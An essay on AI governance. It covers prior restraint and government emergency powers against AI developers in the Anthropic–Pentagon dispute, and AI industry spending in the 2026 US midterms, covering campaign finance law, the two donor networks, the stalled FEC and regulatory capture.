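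The First Amendment limits orders of this kind when they stop someone from publishing. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are bans imposed before publication. In 1979 a federal judge found that the government had overcome it and stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

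Appeals judges have held that the First Amendment protects software source code, but courts have not settled whether it protects weights, which people can't read. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would at least have an argument against a ban. Ben would have a much weaker one, since running a model in secret to make money communicates nothing to the public.

### A fast check that can also transfer the power

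The first argument for strong emergency and procurement powers is speed. Only three days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and the government-wide ban, and officials did not have to show that Anthropic had broken any law. The board, the investors and merger officials would need longer to act against Ben, and some of them might profit from leaving him alone. Compelled disclosure might be the only way people outside the company could learn what he was doing.

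But the government used these powers against Anthropic because the company wanted to limit what the government itself could do. If Hegseth had forced it to supply Claude without restrictions, the two contractual limits would have disappeared. The military would then have been bound only by existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate for AI surveillance. A president already has an army and a police force, so giving him a company's AI capability could be more dangerous than leaving it with the company. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state, as well as chief executives, having exclusive access to advanced AI.

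Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that a president answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while Amodei answers mainly to shareholders and trustees. This is a good argument against letting companies make defence policy, but it is less convincing as a defence of what Hegseth did, because the Pentagon could have used the ordinary remedy of ending the contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the D.C. Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did little to keep advanced AI from the military, so designating the company mostly affected what other suppliers would dare to refuse.

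Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither side has to use threats to win this dispute. In 2026 the White House mostly added voluntary arrangements, including the June executive order on early access to new models and September's White House Accord with six technology companies. The Frontier Act, the House bill on imminent catastrophic risks, would create a binding power to suspend a company's AI development. The Defense Production Act gives the government no comparable power to stop a developer, though an allocation order might deprive the developer of chips. A suspension power would be a much better check on Ben, but would need safeguards, such as published reasons and an early hearing, against the retaliation that Lin found.

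Judges can act within weeks when they want to.

| Government action | Time until a judge's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truman seizes the steel mills, 8 April 1952 | 55 days to the Supreme Court's ruling | The government had to return the mills. |
| The government sues over the Pentagon Papers, 15 June 1971 | 15 days to the Supreme Court's ruling | The newspapers could publish. |
| Trump and Hegseth announce their bans on Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | 27 days to Lin's first injunction | The bans stopped. |
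| Hegseth designates Anthropic under FASCSA, 3 March 2026 | 206 days to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | The designation stayed in force throughout, and the court upheld it. |

At METR's doubling rate, the length of task AI can handle would more than triple in 206 days. A company can survive being excluded from defence contracts for that long, but if it were ordered to hand over its weights, the government could copy them the same day. A judge might later order the government to delete the copies, but would find it hard to check a classified network. A developer that wanted to resist would have to refuse or sue before handing over the weights.

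Anthropic's dispute reached the courts because the company refused to accept "all lawful uses" of its model. A developer that agrees to that term has nothing to sue over, and the people the government might watch with the developer's model can rarely sue either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance lacked standing to sue because they could not show that their own communications would certainly be intercepted.

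## Money in elections: AI companies' spending in the 2026 US midterms

The president and the members of Congress who control such emergency powers have to win elections, and a fortune made from AI can help pay for their campaigns. American law limits how much a person may give a candidate, but allows unlimited spending to get the candidate elected as long as the two don't plan it together. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two rival networks of AI donors spent more than $100 million this way.

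### What the law limits

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap gifts to candidates, because a large gift can be a bribe. It struck down caps on independent spending, which it regarded as speech and thought less likely to buy favours because the candidate has no part in it.

In the 2026 campaign one person could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*. Congress has banned companies from giving their own funds to federal candidates since 1907. But a company can run a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary gifts from its employees. Anthropic formed one in April 2026, and each employee may give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*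 (2026).

Two court rulings in 2010 greatly expanded companies' ability to spend money on elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent election spending by companies. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that if independent spending doesn't corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently don't either. Such groups, known as super PACs, can therefore take unlimited sums from people and companies, but they must report their donors and may not give to candidates. In the 2024 elections, they spent $2.7 billion of the $4.4 billion in independent spending that the Federal Election Commission recorded (FEC (2025)).

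If a super PAC plans an advertisement with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, and a contribution that large is illegal. The Federal Election Commission decides whether an advertisement was coordinated by looking at who paid for it, what it says, and whether the two sides were in contact, for instance through a shared consultant. The rules still allow a lot of cooperation. Campaigns can post their preferred messages and footage on public websites for anyone to use, and in 2024 the Commission let super PACs plan door-to-door canvassing directly with campaigns.

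Donors who want to stay anonymous can give to a nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, because these groups don't have to name their donors publicly. Election work can't be such a group's primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains.

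### NRSC v. FEC

Political parties used to face a separate limit on what they could spend in consultation with their own candidates. For 2026, the limit was $65,300 to $130,600 for a House race and up to $4 million for a Senate race, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down these limits 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*. The Federal Election Commission had sided with the Republicans suing it, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the law.

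The majority held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it, and no longer to prevent "undue influence." Defenders of the limits on coordinated party spending argued that donors would use the party as a conduit, giving it far more than they could give the candidate. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court answered that other rules already deal with this, because a gift earmarked for a candidate counts as a gift to that candidate and parties must disclose their donors.

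The ruling leaves in place the coordination rules for individuals and super PACs, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties* (2026) notes. Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicts that parties and candidates will raise more money jointly, but that super PACs will stay popular because donors can give them any amount.

### One billionaire and one House seat

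Suppose Ben has made a billion dollars by running his employer's unreleased model for his private business, and he wants a candidate named Eve to win a House seat.

| Route | The most Ben can give | Can the spender plan with Eve? | Does the public learn his name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's campaign | $7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Her party's House committee | $44,300 a year | Yes, without limit since June 2026 | Yes |
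| A super PAC | No limit | No | Yes, though possibly after the vote |
| A 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No limit, but elections can't be its main activity | No | Usually not |

If Ben gave a super PAC $25 million, the super PAC could spend about 3,570 times as much supporting Eve as Ben could give her directly. The new party rule adds less for a single donor. Ben could give the party committee at most $88,600 over 2025 and 2026, and he may not direct that money to Eve. But a hundred donors like him could give $8.86 million, and the party could coordinate with Eve on spending all of it on her race.

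Campaign finance limits are poorly suited to valuing the help a private AI capability would give a campaign. If an AI company let a campaign use an unreleased model for free, it would be making an illegal corporate contribution. It could lend the model to a super PAC, which would have to report the loan at its usual price, but nobody could check that figure because a model that isn't for sale has no usual price.

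### Who paid

Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025, heads the network that favours light regulation. It funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million received in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, split between its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026.

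By April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts about $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings by late November. The difference may come from pledges and from the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the disclosed total.

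The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to its central nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and the same amount again later. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. The company disclosed the restriction on its first gift only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, most of the press had assumed Anthropic was paying for election advertisements.

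The restriction matters less than it appears to. A dollar from Anthropic that pays for public education frees another donor's dollar for elections. It also raises the nonprofit's total spending, so the group can spend nearly a dollar more on campaigns before campaigning becomes its main activity.

Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators have written most American AI laws. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to its own committees for state races.

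The largest donors spent most of their money outside the two AI networks. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. That is nearly four times what the two networks spent together. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

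### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, was the main sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, with most votes counted. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and he was the only candidate it opposed.

Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons to doubt that the industry's spending caused Bores's defeat. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had the backing of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. With that money added to Leading the Future's, spending on the two sides was nearly even.

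Bores also gained ground after the attacks began. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent in November 2025 to 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and probably some of his funding. These effects cannot be separated without a comparable race in which nobody spent anything. The industry also did not get a reliable ally in Lasher, who supports a national moratorium on building data centres and disavowed both AI networks in his victory speech.

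### What the win counts can show

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million in independent expenditures, so the higher figure probably includes other kinds of spending. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado.

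These totals are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future did badly in the close general elections it entered. It and an allied committee spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

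The money may work mainly by frightening politicians who never become targets. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, the next year. Fear of similar spending may have helped the law pass, but the industry also had a friendly president. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026.

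Election results won't show whether legislators stay silent on AI because they fear a well-funded opponent, and the public evidence of the spending's influence is mixed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he still publicly supported state AI regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. When AI is this unpopular, voters' views probably matter more to politicians than the threat of spending.

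### Government contractors and foreign nationals

Companies with federal contracts may not contribute to federal campaigns. The ban, 52 U.S.C. 30119, starts when contract negotiations begin and lasts until the work is finished. It also covers gifts to any person "for any political purpose". In 2015 the full D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on gifts to candidates and parties because it guards against contractors paying for contracts. The court didn't decide whether the ban can also cover gifts to super PACs, though the Federal Election Commission has fined contractors for making them.

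The ban on federal contractors' political contributions probably covers most frontier developers. OpenAI and Google sell AI to the Pentagon, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, is a large federal contractor. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for $1, and the statute sets no minimum price. A developer that sells only through a reseller has a better argument that it isn't a contractor, because its contract is with the reseller, not the government.

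There are three large gaps.

- The ban doesn't cover a contractor's executives, employees or shareholders when they give their own money. SpaceX may not pay for a Senate campaign, but Musk may.
- It doesn't cover state and local elections, where state law decides.
- A separate affiliate that has no contracts may be free to give.

The ban can be hard to apply, as the case of the AI search company Perplexity shows. Leading the Future reported $100,000 from an entity called Perplex AI on 22 August 2025. In November the GSA (2025), which buys supplies for federal agencies, announced a direct agreement with Perplexity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls Perplexity a contractor and Perplex AI a "technically separate entity". The gift's legality may depend on how separate the two are and when Perplexity began negotiating the agreement, neither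 of which is public.

Few cases lead to a fine, and the fines are small even for clear violations. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reports that the Commission fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 for giving a super PAC $300,000, or about 19 cents per dollar given.

Foreign nationals, apart from lawful permanent residents, may not give or spend money in federal, state or local elections in the United States. An American company with foreign investors can still spend on elections if it uses money earned in the United States and Americans make the decisions. This rule matters to several AI developers that have Gulf or Japanese investors. A foreign donor could try to conceal a donation by routing it through an American company, and investigators have been less likely to notice since the Treasury ended most reporting of company ownership.

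### A commission that can't vote

The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a fine, write a rule or answer a candidate's legal question. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, others resigned, and nobody has replaced them. The commission has had fewer than four members since May 2025 and now has two.

Since losing its quorum, the Federal Election Commission has not resolved an enforcement case or approved any new penalties, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). In the previous twelve months it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases. In 95 of them, the five-year period for seeking civil penalties is close to expiring, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, so some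 violators will escape penalties because the commission could not vote.

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs in Leading the Future's network, had hidden which companies they were paying. Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint is still pending, and the allegation may never be tested.

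Staff still publish the reports that candidates and committees file, so the public can see most of the money. But reports can arrive too late to inform voters. Building the Future, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on Graham. At the start of December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no donations to the super PAC.

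The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and wilful violations, though it answers to a president accused in one of the pending complaints. A person who files a complaint can sue the Commission for failing to act. If a judge orders the Commission to act and it doesn't within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged violator directly. Such a case would start long after the conduct it concerns, as the NAACP's suit against xAI did.

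The majority in *NRSC v. FEC* relied on the earmarking rule to stop donors from using parties as conduits, but the FEC currently can't punish anyone who breaks that rule.

### The fight over pre-emption

The two networks disagree most about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework and says differing state rules would slow American companies. Critics such as The Tech Oversight Project (2026) say its real aim is to remove state laws without replacing them with anything comparable.

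The risk from a federal pre-emption law depends on what it says. A law as strict as SB 53 or the RAISE Act would give developers one rulebook and protect people in all fifty states. A bare ban on state AI laws would remove the duties that an employee such as Cara, the researcher who wants to report Ben, can now accuse her employer of breaching. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which was close to a bare ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override state law by itself, and Congress had still not passed a pre-emption statute when the midterms took place.

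Blocking a law takes much less influence than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the same rule makes it hard for the industry to get Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, so those laws remain in force for now.

### Capture or ordinary lobbying

Companies are entitled to argue for laws they like, and spending money on an election doesn't show that anyone has captured a regulator. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss, that anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, show that actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and plausibly caused it.

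Leading the Future's campaign meets only part of this test. Its intention is clear, and it spent $8 million against the author of a state AI law. But Congress hasn't adopted the policy its donors want, and the new majorities are less friendly to them. The campaign is an expensive attempt at influence, but it is too early to call it capture. The stalled Commission looks more worrying, because a regulator has stopped working, which benefits the people it regulates. However, the vacancies began for reasons unrelated to AI, and there is no evidence that AI donors caused them.

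The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, engage an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for them. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor with real access might well discover Ben's private use of the model, which most of the laws in earlier sections would miss. But the company would break no law by ignoring the auditor, unless it misled customers or investors about what it was doing. The Accord would be evidence of capture if officials used it as a reason to drop binding rules they would otherwise have adopted.

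Industry support for two California bills raises a similar problem. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits by people their models injured. Developers would gain a lot from that defence, and certifiers competing for their fees would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Those rules would reduce the main danger of SB 813, so supporting both bills would be more defensible than supporting SB 813 alone.

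Rules that companies support can still be worth having. A developer knows which safety tests are practical, and legislators may get a modest law years before they could pass a strict one over the industry's opposition. A statute also binds competitors that never agreed to it and companies whose leaders have since changed their minds. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and that law now gives Cara much of her legal protection.

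SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, which partly answers the usual objection that large companies favour rules small rivals can't afford to follow. A bill is better judged by whether it restrains its supporters, and whether someone they don't pay can enforce it, than by who supports it. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let governments verify developers' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That law would restrain Anthropic too, but it would apply to Ben only if "deployment" covered models used only inside the company.
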